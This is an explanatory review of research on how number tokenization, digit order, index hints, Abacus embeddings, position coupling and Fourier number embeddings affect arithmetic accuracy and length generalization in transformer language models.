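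In the worked example, the fourth digit is the 3 that moved from the first pair of chunks into the second answer token, so the error occurs where the boundary has shifted. The shift alone does not explain the pattern, because the seventh digit, the first digit of 36, also moved across a boundary, but GPT-3.5 got it wrong only some of the time.

OpenAI's interface also returned the five most probable tokens at each step, and these suggest that GPT-3.5 was guessing the fourth digit. Singh and Strouse estimated the entropy of its choice, a measure of uncertainty, at about 2.06, compared with 2.3 for a random guess among ten digits. The entropy was almost the same whether the answer was right or wrong, so the few correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

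In the other 900 problems, the answer was as long as the longer addend. In 600 of these, the addends had different lengths, so their left-to-right chunks did not match each other. GPT-3.5 made only 56 errors in all 900 problems, so it answered at least 90% of those 600 correctly. It could evidently line up mismatched addends, but it failed when the answer's chunks matched neither addend's.

In nearly all the remaining errors, in both directions, the last digit of an output token was off by one. That digit would change if the model mishandled a carry from the next token.

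GPT-3.5 could correct for the misalignment if it first rewrote the problem with commas. When the worked examples did this, the model was almost as accurate as on problems that already had commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped less. The model could convert one format into the other, but apparently not while computing a single token.

These figures describe models from 2023. The effect remained strong in later versions of GPT-3.5, shrank in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse suggest that larger models compensate better, but this explanation requires GPT-4 Turbo to be smaller than GPT-4, which they could only presume.

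Later experiments found a similar effect in open models, where researchers can change the tokenizer directly. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* changed Llama-3-8B-Instruct's tokenizer to split numbers from the right, without retraining the model. Average accuracy on addition rose from 69.9% to 79.1%, but accuracy on the other operations did not change significantly. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) made the same change to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for ten-digit addition and subtraction, and reported a gain of over 33% in large-number arithmetic.

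Llama 3's results also include an exception. Cutting from the left did slightly better when the addends' length was a multiple of three and the answer had an extra digit. For example, in 999 + 111 = 1110, the answer is cut into 111|0, so its digits don't line up with those of the addends. Llama 3 could therefore handle at least some sums of the kind that GPT-3.5 failed on, although the tests did not cover the same lengths.

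### A fix that came from behaviour

Singh and Strouse compared models' answers and found that right-to-left chunks help, but they did not examine any model's internal vectors. They wrote that it remained unclear how language models add. They knew of the causal trace by Stolfo and colleagues, but it covered only numbers that fit in a single token, so it could not explain errors at the boundary between tokens. They suggested that interpretability researchers study the fourth-digit error, because this behaviour might reveal the underlying algorithm.

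*A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) builds on the same behavioural evidence, citing the improvement from right-to-left grouping. It points out that commas group digits without indicating each group's magnitude. Its proposed tokenizer adds magnitude markers to three-digit groups. These resemble the place-value markers that Nogueira and colleagues used five years earlier.

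### A calculator that needed left-aligned digits

Aligning numbers from the right is not always better. In *IGC* (January 2025), Dietz and Klakow built a calculator into Llama-3.1-8B. They attached the Integrated Gated Calculator, a module with 17 million parameters, after an early layer and left the model's own weights unchanged. One part of the module reads the operands and the operator from the model's vectors and places each digit in a numbered slot. Ordinary code then performs the calculation exactly. Another part feeds the result back into the vectors from which the model writes its answer, using learned gates that can avoid interfering with the model's other work.

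The module averaged 99% accuracy on an arithmetic benchmark with numbers of up to five digits, compared with 70% for fine-tuning an add-on of the same size without a calculator. But the result depended on how the digits filled the slots. Dietz and Klakow first tried the intuitive arrangement, with the units digit always in the last slot, but training often failed to converge or did no better than fine-tuning. They solved the problem by always putting the leading digit in the first slot and marking the empty slots at the end.

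Llama 3.1's tokenizer explains the difference. Because it cuts from the left, the fourth digit from the left is always the first digit of the second token. The position of the fourth digit from the right depends on the length of the number, as these examples show:

- 12345678 becomes 123|456|78, so the 5 is in the middle of the second token.
- 123456789 becomes 123|456|789, so the 6 is at the end of the second token.

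A module that fills its slots from the right has to work out the length before it can place a single digit.

This is only weak evidence against right-to-left tokenization, since Dietz and Klakow never changed Llama's tokenizer. They changed the format inside their module and found that it should match the tokenizer. Place value also mattered less to their module than to a language model, because the module only had to copy the digits correctly and ordinary code did the adding. They chose the format by trial and by inspecting Llama's tokens. They cite earlier work on tokenization, but no study of the mechanisms models use to add.

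### Training the same model with different tokenizers

Adding commas to the numbers given to a trained model doesn't show which tokenizer is best to train with. Singh and Strouse said the ideal experiment would train the same architecture on the same data with different number tokens, but that this was too expensive for academic researchers. Hugging Face later ran a modest version, training models of about 1.45 billion parameters on about 120 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. The table gives the models' average accuracy on arithmetic questions with five worked examples in the prompt.

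| Digits | Plain BPE | Three digits, from the left | Three digits, from the right | Single digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% | 75% | 76% |
| 2 | 37% | 43% | 46% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| 4 | 3% | 4% | 6% | 18% |
| 5 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% |

In Hugging Face's test, splitting numbers into single digits clearly worked best for numbers with three or more digits. Splitting into three-digit chunks from the right worked better than splitting from the left at every length, although it did not improve multiplication. The tokenizers differed less on word problems. The test was not perfectly controlled, because larger vocabularies need more parameters for embeddings, and Hugging Face compensated by giving those models fewer layers. Accuracy was also very low on longer numbers, because the questions mixed all four operations and included decimals.

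Single digits also did best in smaller comparisons. *Number Cookbook* (2024) trained models of 0.9 billion parameters on integer addition, decimal addition and multiplication, with tokens of up to one, two or three digits. Single-digit tokens gave the best results on problems within the training range and led by a wide margin on problems outside it. The gap was smaller in larger models, but the longer tokens never did clearly better. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) also found that single digits consistently outperformed three-digit tokens. The drawback of single digits is that they use more tokens, so a nine-digit number takes nine instead of three.

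### Reading numbers or writing them

Alignment cannot fully explain why single digits work better, because three-digit numbers fit into one token each and so are already aligned. Another possible explanation comes from a 2025 study of digit circuits, in which Baeumel and colleagues suggested that a model's task differs between the two kinds of tokenizer. A model with three-digit tokens has to work out 578 all at once, while a model with single-digit tokens can write the 5 and leave the rest for later.

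In training, a model receives one correction for each token it writes. If the right answer is 578 and the model writes 579 as a single token, the correction doesn't reflect that the first two digits were right. When each digit is a separate token, each gets its own correction.

In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) tested the idea by tokenizing questions and answers differently. They trained four-layer models from scratch on sums below 1,000, with the digits reversed so that no carry required looking ahead. For each model, the table gives the average accuracy of the five versions they chose to probe because those versions were highly accurate.

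| Tokens in the question | Tokens in the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% |
| Single digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the answer's tokens cause the difference, because models that wrote the same kind of token learned at a similar pace and with similar reliability. But in the table, splitting only the question into digits raised accuracy from 85.3% to 98.9%, as much as splitting only the answer did. So the input tokens may affect the best result a model can reach, even if the output tokens determine how reliably it reaches that result.

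Their probes support the conclusion better. In models that wrote single digits, linear probes at the "=" could recover only the first digit the model had to write, whichever tokens the question used. In models that wrote whole numbers, the probes could recover all three digits by the last layer. When Baeumel and colleagues restored the normal digit order, so that the first digit depended on later columns, the probes found information about the next digit in the single-digit models too. In the single-digit model that read whole numbers, probe accuracy on that digit rose from 12%, close to chance, to 69%.

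The experiment used models of about 3.4 million parameters, so the size of the effect in a large language model is unknown. Baeumel and colleagues published it in September 2026, four years after PaLM adopted single digits, so it could not have influenced the fix it helps to explain. Fu and colleagues found that, as well as affecting accuracy, tokenization can determine whether a model trained on addition develops periodic features.

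### How much training matters

Models that split numbers into the same tokens can differ widely in accuracy. *Tokenization and the Arithmetic Cliff*, a personal project page, tested small instruction-tuned models that give each digit its own token. On sums of three-digit numbers, Qwen2.5-0.5B got 90% right, while SmolLM2-1.7B got none right despite having more than three times as many parameters. Within the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy on ten-digit numbers rose from 1% in the smallest model to 88% in the one with 14 billion parameters.

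The page attributes the first gap to Qwen's training on arithmetic. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the page includes no comparison in which only the training varies. It also wrongly lists Llama 3 among the models with single-digit tokens. The results show that digit tokens are not enough for good arithmetic, but unlike the Hugging Face experiment, they do not measure how much a tokenizer contributes when the training is the same.

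A more serious challenge comes from *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* (2026), which tested three alternatives to standard BPE: digit chunking, special encodings for numbers, and models that read raw bytes. None offered a better combination of arithmetic and general language ability than standard BPE. The digit-chunking model was made by distillation, which transferred what an existing model had learned to one with different tokens. The result is therefore stronger evidence against changing an existing model's tokenizer than against training with digit tokens from the start.

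### What current models use

Developers still differ in how they split numbers. Meta switched from single digits in Llama 2 to groups of up to three in Llama 3. DeepSeek-V2 used single digits, but DeepSeek-V3 has whole tokens for three-digit numbers, which Fu and colleagues used in their analysis. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports single digits for Qwen models and three-digit tokens for the open models that OpenAI released in 2025. The table also covers models that Baeumel and colleagues, Fu and colleagues, and Dietz and Klakow examined, including some from 2024 that recent studies still use.

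| Model | Year | Number tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2024 | Single digits |
| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | Single digits |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | Up to three digits, from the left |
| OLMo 2 | 2024 | Up to three digits |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | Single digits |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | Up to three digits |
| OpenAI's open models | 2025 | Up to three digits |
| Claude | 2025 and 2026 | Undisclosed |

Hugging Face mentions a rumour that Claude's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the right, but does not confirm it. OpenAI's closed models may split numbers differently from its open models.

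Researchers often don't report how the models they test split numbers, even when this information is public. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025, and only 11 mentioned it. Another 83 compared models with different kinds of number token without pointing out the difference. When one model scores higher in these comparisons, the reader cannot tell how much of its lead comes from the tokenizer.

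## Reversed digits, index hints and Abacus embeddings

Even when every digit has its own token, a model has to line up the columns and work out the carries, and both get harder as the numbers get longer. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers made long addition easier by reversing the digits, labelling each digit with its place, or building the place into the positional embedding. They tested these methods mainly on small models trained only on arithmetic.

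### Writing the last digit first

If a model writes the last digit of a sum first, it can work out each carry before it reaches the next column. In July 2023, Nayoung Lee and colleagues measured the benefit in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*. They trained a model with 10.6 million parameters from scratch on sums of numbers with up to three digits. A plain example was written 128+367=495, while the reversed version was written 128+367=594 with a dollar sign at each end.

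With plain examples, accuracy levelled off slightly above 85%, even with 10,000 of them. With reversed examples, it rose rapidly to nearly 100% somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. This comparison may overstate the effect of digit order, because only the reversed examples had dollar signs, which replaced zero-padding. Lee and colleagues had found that zero-padding helped in both formats.

They also tested whether the model applied the same rule in every column. They left the digit 5 out of one column of the training numbers, then tested sums with a 5 in that column. With reversed answers, the model got 85% of these sums right when 5 had been left out of the hundreds column, 94% for the tens and 66% for the units. The model could therefore transfer some of what it learned from one column to another.

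Even with reversed digits, the model was accurate on numbers of the lengths in its training data but did poorly on longer ones. Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on reversed sums could lower its accuracy if it had already learned from ordinary text.

They justified reversal by pointing to how people add on paper and by giving a short proof that a model writing the first digit first needs access to every digit from the start. They cited an interpretability study of GPT-2 as related work but did not base the format on it. As Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) note in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Nogueira and colleagues had already tried reversed addition in 2021. It partly worked on longer numbers, but only in models with 3 billion parameters.

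Baeumel and colleagues probed small single-digit models and found signs of looking ahead only when the answer was in normal order, which fits the usual explanation of why reversal helps. However, *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) complicates the comparison with school arithmetic. It tracked the error in each digit while small transformers learned to add four numbers. The models learned the higher digits before the lower ones, even when the answer was reversed, possibly because a rough estimate is often enough for the leading digit, while the last digit requires an exact calculation. When GPT-2-XL learned addition from scratch, it too was least reliable on the last digit. Reversal can still help a model reach the right answer, but the model doesn't necessarily learn the columns in the order it writes them.

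### Why reversal is not enough

In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023), Shen, Bubeck and colleagues showed how much reversal depends on alignment. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on 300,000 multiplication problems with numbers of up to five digits. They tried reversing the product, an idea they credited to Lee and colleagues, and padding the numbers with zeros to a fixed length so that each place value always falls at the same position in the sequence.

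| Format | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67% | 8% | 1% |
| Reversed product | 100% | 28% | 2% |
| Padding | 86% | 73% | 59% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the longest problems, reversing the digits barely helped without padding, and padding alone was not enough. With both, a model trained on numbers of up to 15 digits got 84% of the 15-by-15-digit products right, and at least 99% at every length up to 12 by 12.

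Padding works only up to the length chosen in advance, so Shen and colleagues tried other methods for longer sums. They trained models on numbers of up to ten digits, with the working written out column by column. With the basic format, the model failed completely on 11-digit numbers because it left out some digits and stopped after ten steps. They concluded that the model relied on the digits' absolute positions.

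To discourage this, they inserted random spaces into the training examples, which raised accuracy on 11-digit sums to 99%, but accuracy on 12-digit sums was only 9%. Another format, which repeated the remaining digits at every step of the working, reached 96% on 12-digit sums and 55% on 13-digit ones. Attaching a random vector to each token in place of the positional embedding, so that the model could distinguish repeated digits, worked about as well. These gains were small compared with later ones, but they suggested that position was the main obstacle.

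### A programming language for transformers

In October 2023, a group at Apple, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, studied which procedures a transformer's design allows it to carry out with the same weights at every input length. They were not the group that studied waves in GPT-2-XL. They reasoned that a model that learns such a procedure from short examples should also be able to use it on longer ones.

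To describe these procedures, they adapted RASP, a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published in 2021. Some of its basic operations change each token's value separately, as an MLP layer does. Others select earlier tokens that meet a condition and combine their values, as attention does. A program cannot contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

RASP allows some programs that a transformer could represent in theory but would struggle to learn. The Apple group therefore defined a stricter version, RASP-L, in which values are small whole numbers. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or move one step forwards or backwards, but cannot do other arithmetic with positions, such as halving one to find the middle of a prompt. The researchers reasoned that positional embeddings might support such arithmetic on 20 tokens but not on 50.

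They then conjectured that a transformer is likely to extend a task to longer inputs under three conditions:

- A single transformer can do the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program can describe how.
- The training examples are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on them.

Ordinary addition fails the simplicity test. To write each digit of the answer, a program has to find the matching digits in both numbers, which requires forbidden arithmetic on positions. If the answer is written in normal order, the program also has to pass carries from right to left before writing anything. As the conjecture predicts, the group's models did no better than chance on sums five or more tokens longer than those in training.

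### Adding with index hints

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues changed the format so that a short program would exist. They put a label, or index hint, before every digit, with the same label for the same place value. In a6b7c5 + a1b6c3 = a7b3c9, for example, all the numbers are reversed, so "a" marks the units, and the sum is 576 + 361 = 937. The Apple group itself reversed only the answer and padded both numbers with a leading zero. In that format, 457 + 545 becomes

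a0b4c5d7 + a0b5c4d5

and the answer, 1002, becomes d2c0b0a1.

Their program for this format works as follows:

1. For each digit of the second number, find the same label in the first number and add the digit that follows it. Here the column sums are 0, 9, 9 and 12.
2. After each label in the answer, look up the column sum for that label.
3. Check the previous column. It produced a carry if its sum was more than 9, or if its sum was exactly 9 and the answer digit was 0.
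4. Add any carry to the current column sum and write the last digit of the result.

| Label | Column sum | Previous column | Carry | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 12 | None | 0 | 2 |
| c | 9 | Sum of 12 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 9 | Sum of 9, digit 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a | 0 | Sum of 9, digit 0 | 1 | 1 |

The third step means the program doesn't have to trace the whole chain of carries. If a column adds up to 9 and the model wrote 0, a carry must have come into that column, so one also goes out. The answer written so far contains all the information needed for the next step. With the digits in normal order, the program has to find where each chain of carries begins, so the program is much longer.

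The program matches the labels with a function modelled on induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in trained transformers in 2022. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Because the same digit can occur in many places, an induction head is of little use in addition without labels that it can match unambiguously.

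The researchers trained six-layer models with index hints, using 20 random starts for each setting. Both digit orders worked on longer sums of random numbers, which usually have only short chains of carries. The researchers then tested sums with the longest possible chain, such as 381 + 619 = 1000. With reversed answers, most runs solved 50-digit problems of this kind perfectly once the training numbers were longer than 40 digits. Models that wrote answers in the normal order did not generalize to longer chains at all.

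Under this conjecture, training on random numbers might let the model learn a shorter rule that ignores long carry chains. The researchers therefore gave short and long chains equal weight in training, and models then extended normal-order addition to long chains too. This result supports the conjecture better than an explanation made after the fact would.

### How mechanistic was this reasoning?

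Zhou, Bradley and colleagues called their conjecture "phenomenological" rather than mechanistic. They did not claim that a trained model's weights would resemble the program, and they did not examine the internals of the addition models to check. They described their motivation as the dual of mechanistic interpretability, because they predicted whether a model would work before training it, while interpretability researchers usually study a model that already works.

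Even so, their reasoning was partly mechanistic. They worked out what attention and MLP layers can easily compute, then designed a format to suit those operations. Their program also relied on induction heads, a general copying mechanism that interpretability researchers had found in trained models. Interpretability therefore contributed to index hints, but only indirectly, because induction heads don't explain how models add, and the program uses neither waves nor a bag of heuristics.

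The index hints also had a precedent in the place-value markers that Nogueira and colleagues tried in 2021. The Apple group acknowledged earlier work with such markers but said that work had not explained why they helped. The group used RASP-L to explain why and to guide its choice of format.

The theory has gaps. Failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists, and the group conceded that some of RASP-L's restrictions may look contrived. The theory also explains little of how the choice of positional embedding affects results. Models with rotary positional embeddings, which many open language models use, did worse on longer inputs than models with ordinary learned ones, even though the tasks and programs were the same.

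### From labels to positional embeddings

Index hints lengthen the input and double the number of tokens the model must generate for the answer. A positional embedding can provide the same information without extra tokens, but the usual kinds do not encode which column a digit is in.

An absolute positional embedding gives each position in the sequence its own learned vector. A model that has never trained on sequences of 100 tokens has not learned a useful vector for the hundredth position. Relative embeddings depend on the distance between two tokens, and the model applies them when attention compares the two. Rotary embeddings (RoPE), for example, rotate each token's vector by an angle that depends on its position before attention compares the vectors.

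FIRE, which Shanda Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, handles longer sequences better. It adds to each attention score the value

B(i, j) = f( log(c(i − j) + 1) / log(c · max(i, L) + 1) )

where i is the current position, j is an earlier one, f is a small neural network, and c and L are learned. The fraction stays between 0 and 1 however long the sequence becomes, so f never receives an input outside that range. But distance still does not identify a column, because it varies with the length of the numbers.

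Ruoss and colleagues proposed another remedy, randomized positions, in 2023. During training, they numbered the tokens of a short sequence with random numbers drawn from a much larger range and put in increasing order. This trains the model on large position numbers without long training examples.

*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization but Not Robustly* (2024) used randomized positions with FIRE. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reports that this method extended addition to 2.5 times the training length. But the results depended heavily on the random seed. Some models were nearly perfect on 100-digit sums, while others got none right at 90 digits.

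### The Abacus algorithm

McLeish and colleagues suspected that aligning digits was harder for a transformer than adding them. Their Abacus embeddings, published in May 2024, number the digits within each number instead of across the whole sequence. The method has five steps:

1. Reverse the digits of every number and give each digit its own token.
2. Find each unbroken run of digits.
3. Number the digits in each run 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give every other symbol 0.
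4. During training, start each run at a randomly chosen value from 1 to k instead of at 1. Use the same starting value for all the numbers in a training batch.
5. Look up the learned vector for each digit's index and add it to the digit's embedding.

After reversal, 457 + 545 = 1002 becomes 754 + 545 = 2001. The table shows the indices, with a starting value of 37 as an example from training.

| Token | 7 | 5 | 4 | + | 5 | 4 | 5 | = | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
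|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Abacus index after training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Abacus index in training | 37 | 38 | 39 | 0 | 37 | 38 | 39 | 0 | 37 | 38 | 39 | 40 |

All the units digits share one vector, all the tens digits share another, and so on. Once the model has written the 2, whose index is 1, it needs the two digits with index 2. This is still true if 57 replaces 457, which brings the tens digits closer together but does not change their indices.

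Reversing the digits is essential here for alignment as well as for carries. In normal order, index 1 would mark the hundreds digit of 457 but the tens digit of 45.

The random start trains the model on large indices. Without it, a model trained on 20-digit numbers would never use the vectors beyond index 21, because the longest possible answer has 21 digits. If k is 100, training reaches index 120. McLeish and colleagues adapted this idea from randomized positions but kept the indices of adjacent digits consecutive.

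### From 20 digits to 100

The researchers trained small transformers on 20 million sums of numbers with up to 20 digits, giving equal weight to every pair of lengths. Each model trained for one day on a single graphics processor. They tested the models on adding pairs of longer numbers, with up to 100 digits each. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The main results are averages over three runs.

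With Abacus embeddings alone, standard models averaged 92.9% on these longer sums. Two changes to the architecture raised the figure to 99.1%:

- Input injection adds the original input embeddings again at every layer, so later layers still have direct access to the digits. In some settings, this alone halved the errors.
- Looping runs the same layers more than once. The best 16-layer arrangement had eight distinct layers that ran twice, with 64 million parameters instead of 122 million.

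The looped models were also trained on a mixture of two losses, one computed after the full number of repetitions and one after a smaller random number.

The combined changes removed 87% of the remaining errors, but Abacus embeddings made the larger difference. In the addition tests, they did better than either FIRE or no positional embeddings with every architecture the researchers compared. Adding them to models with RoPE or FIRE also helped those models with longer sums, especially the ones with FIRE.

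Results on a simpler task support the explanation that the gain comes from alignment. The researchers asked models to combine two strings of zeros and ones of different lengths, keeping the single 1 in its original place. This requires alignment but no carrying. Models with Abacus embeddings again handled longer inputs than models with the alternatives, although accuracy was lower than for addition. In most errors, the model wrote one zero too many or too few.

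Sorting tests show what Abacus embeddings leave out. The models trained on lists of up to ten numbers, each up to ten digits long, and then had to sort longer numbers or longer lists. The table gives the share of lists that eight-layer models sorted perfectly.

| Test | FIRE | Abacus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of up to 30 digits | 55.3% | 68.6% | 67.3% |
| Lists of up to 30 numbers | 21.4% | 9.7% | 21.1% |

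Abacus embeddings helped with longer numbers but hurt with longer lists. They encode a digit's place within its number but not which number in the list it belongs to. Combining them with FIRE kept most of the advantages of each.

### Limits of Abacus embeddings

The random starting value sets a hard limit on length. In one test, McLeish and colleagues set k to 101 and trained on 20-digit numbers, which covers indices up to 121, just enough for the sum of two 120-digit numbers. Five looped models got at least 95% of those sums right. A larger k extends the range, but the highest indices occur rarely in training, and the models used them poorly. Because the models have already practised with each index, they generalize only in the number of columns they can process in one sum.

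The models were trained only on artificial tasks such as addition, multiplication and sorting. The researchers did not test how Abacus embeddings affect a model's handling of ordinary language, so showing that they work with RoPE in an addition model is only a first step towards using them in a general-purpose model. A language model would also need digit-level tokenization and a program that reverses every number in its input and output. Models that tokenize numbers in three-digit chunks would need a different version of the method.

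McLeish and colleagues gave two reasons for designing the embeddings. In earlier studies and their own first experiments, transformers struggled with long addition even with reversed digits and plentiful training data. They also noted that people begin long addition by lining up the columns. They cite none of the research on circuits that add. The only mechanistic interpretability paper they cite is the 2022 study of induction heads, in connection with index hints.

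The interpretability research therefore had at most an indirect influence on Abacus embeddings, through the index hints, which the embeddings were meant to replace. After developing the embeddings, McLeish and colleagues looked briefly inside a trained model, plotting how its predictions for a 100-digit sum changed with each repetition of a looped layer. They suggested that future work could use such plots to interpret models.

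### Position coupling

Hanseul Cho and colleagues published a similar design, also in May 2024. *Position Coupling* gives digits of the same place value the same position number. It also partly explains why position matters so much, by proving that a one-layer transformer without positional encoding must give the same first answer token to any two prompts that contain the same tokens, in any order, and end in "=".

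For example, 457 + 542 is 999 and 754 + 542 is 1296, but both prompts contain the same digits. A single attention layer that ignores position receives the same collection of tokens in each case, so it cannot get the first digit right for both sums. Reversing the answers does not help, because the last digits, 9 and 6, also differ. In the paper's experiments, one-layer models failed at addition without position coupling. The proof does not cover other positional encodings or deeper models, which can recover some information about order because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it.

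A month later, *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) proposed a more general form of the same principle. Its method assigns a vector to each pair of positions, instead of giving each token a position, and uses that vector when attention compares the two. Pairs that play the same role in the task share a vector. Ordinary relative embeddings are a special case, in which pairs share a vector whenever their two positions are the same distance apart.

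### Adding more steps for longer sums

All these methods supply information about a number's structure from outside the model. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) tried instead to give the model more computation as the numbers grew. They extended RASP-L to tasks that repeat one short program a number of times that depends on the input's length.

Their example was binary addition in normal order. Each repetition adds the digits in every column without carrying, works out which columns produce a carry, and moves those carries to the next column. Adding 011 and 001 this way gives 010 with a carry of 010, then 000 with a carry of 100, and finally 100. Repeating the same program can therefore move a carry along the whole number, one column at a time.

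The models repeated the same layers and produced the whole answer at once, after the last repetition. They had no positional embeddings, because RASP-L does not include them. After training on numbers of up to 19 binary digits, they were still almost perfect on numbers about ten digits longer, where ordinary models failed. A model with a fixed number of repetitions, as in McLeish and colleagues' work, did better than a standard model but worse than models that could adjust the number.

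This second fix also came from reasoning about what a transformer can compute, without an analysis of a trained model's addition circuit. Fan and colleagues' method removed the need for reversed digits and index hints, but during training it must be given the number of repetitions each problem takes. After training, the model can stop at the repetition where its confidence in its answer is highest.

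## Number embeddings built from the Fourier findings

FoNE, short for Fourier Number Embedding, is the first fix described here that came from research into how language models add. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025) wrote that the Fourier features inside pre-trained models inspired its design. Four of the five authors had reported those features in the 2024 study of GPT-2-XL. The team released *FoNE* in February 2025, and it appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

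FoNE calculates a number's embedding from its value instead of learning it from text, so each number takes one token, whatever its length.

### Encoding 18

FoNE places a number on several circles, one for each digit. The position on a circle with period T is

φ(x, T) = [cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T)]

and the periods are powers of ten: 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Decimals need shorter periods as well, with 1 for tenths and 0.1 for hundredths. The table shows the values for 18 with room for three digits.

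| Period | Angle | Cosine | Sine | Remainder it encodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 288° | 0.309 | −0.951 | 8 |
| 100 | 64.8° | 0.426 | 0.905 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 6.48° | 0.994 | 0.113 | 18 |

These six values fill the first six places of the embedding, and zeros fill the rest. The model adds the result to the learned embedding of a special number token, which stands in for every number in the text. Zhou and colleagues also tried a learned linear layer in place of the zeros, and it worked about as well.

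The circle with period 100 is enough in theory to identify any number from 0 to 99, but adding the circle with period 10 makes neighbouring numbers easier to tell apart. With period 100, 18 and 19 are only 3.6° apart, a distance of 0.06 on a circle of radius 1. With period 10 they are 36° apart, a distance of 0.62, so a small error is much less likely to turn one into the other. The gap on the largest circle shrinks as numbers get more digits, and with a period of one million, neighbouring whole numbers are 0.00036° apart.

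### Reading the answer

When the model predicts the number token, a separate step reads the digits from the model's final vector. For each digit, it compares two of the vector's values with ten points on a circle, which stand for the digits 0 to 9, and picks the best match. For 18 + 64 = 82, the first pair of values should point to 72°, the position of 2, and the second pair to 288°, the position of 8.

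During training, the model receives a separate correction for each digit, as it would with single-digit tokens, but it produces all the digits at once.

The output circles differ slightly from the input circles. On the input circle with period 100, the angle depends on the units as well as the tens. If the model only added the angles for 18 and 64, it would get 295.2°, which is close enough to 288°, the output angle for 8, to give the right tens digit. For 18 + 1, it would get 68.4°, which is closer to the output angle for 2 (72°) than to the one for 1 (36°). The model therefore has to remove the contribution of the units before writing the tens digit. The Clock algorithm alone would not do this, and Zhou and colleagues did not examine how their trained models do it.

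### Less data and shorter training

In the main experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained transformers with about 38 million parameters from random weights on one arithmetic task at a time. The best-known result is for adding six-digit decimals with three digits after the point. A model using FoNE reached 99% accuracy after training on 6,400 examples, while models using single-digit or subword tokens needed 409,600, 64 times as many. The FoNE model reached 100% with 51,200 examples. With 3,200, it already did better than a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a pre-trained model with about a billion parameters.

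The next table compares the methods on larger training sets. It includes xVal, an older single-token method. The times are for one pass through the decimal addition data, and the multiplication problems have products of up to eight digits.

| Method | Training time | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 3 min 18 s | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |
| Single digits | 11 min 48 s | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
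| Subword tokens | 6 min 46 s | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |
| xVal | 3 min 17 s | 0.44% | 3.41% | 0% |

With enough data, splitting numbers into single digits was almost as accurate as FoNE on addition and subtraction. On those tasks, FoNE's advantage is mainly that it needs less data and time. Its lead in accuracy is much larger on multiplication.

Zhou and colleagues report perfect scores on six-digit integer addition, six-digit decimal addition, five-digit subtraction and three-digit multiplication, on test sets of at least 100,000 problems. The multiplication claim is less secure than the others, because in follow-up tests they report multiplication accuracy between 99.25% and 99.99% without giving the length of the numbers.

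The usual 64-bit number format represents only about 15 digits exactly, so the angles calculated for longer numbers become unreliable. Zhou and colleagues therefore split 60-digit numbers into groups of five digits, encoded each group separately and joined the results into one embedding. An eight-layer model averaged 97.42% accuracy on sums of up to 60 digits, writing each answer in a single step. It had trained on numbers of the same lengths, so this did not test length generalization.

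To improve length generalization, they combined FoNE with Abacus embeddings. Each digit kept its own token, and FoNE replaced only the embeddings of the ten digits. After training on numbers of up to ten digits, the combined models did better than Abacus alone on sums of up to 50 digits in all three pairs of runs.

### From arithmetic to ordinary text

Numbers in ordinary text appear in forms such as "$99.99", "1,234.56" and "3.14e-2". A general-purpose model using FoNE would need a separate parser to find each number and convert it to a value before the text reaches the model. Developers would also have to choose in advance the maximum number of digits before and after the decimal point for the whole model.

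Zhou and colleagues left pre-training for future work in the first version of their paper, then added two experiments in the 2026 version. In one, they trained a 117-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of web text with each of four ways of handling numbers. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on only the words in passages that also contained numbers. FoNE scored 46.9, xVal 49.2, single digits 55.9 and BPE 67.4. These scores suggest that FoNE does not harm a model's language, but the experiment did not test arithmetic.

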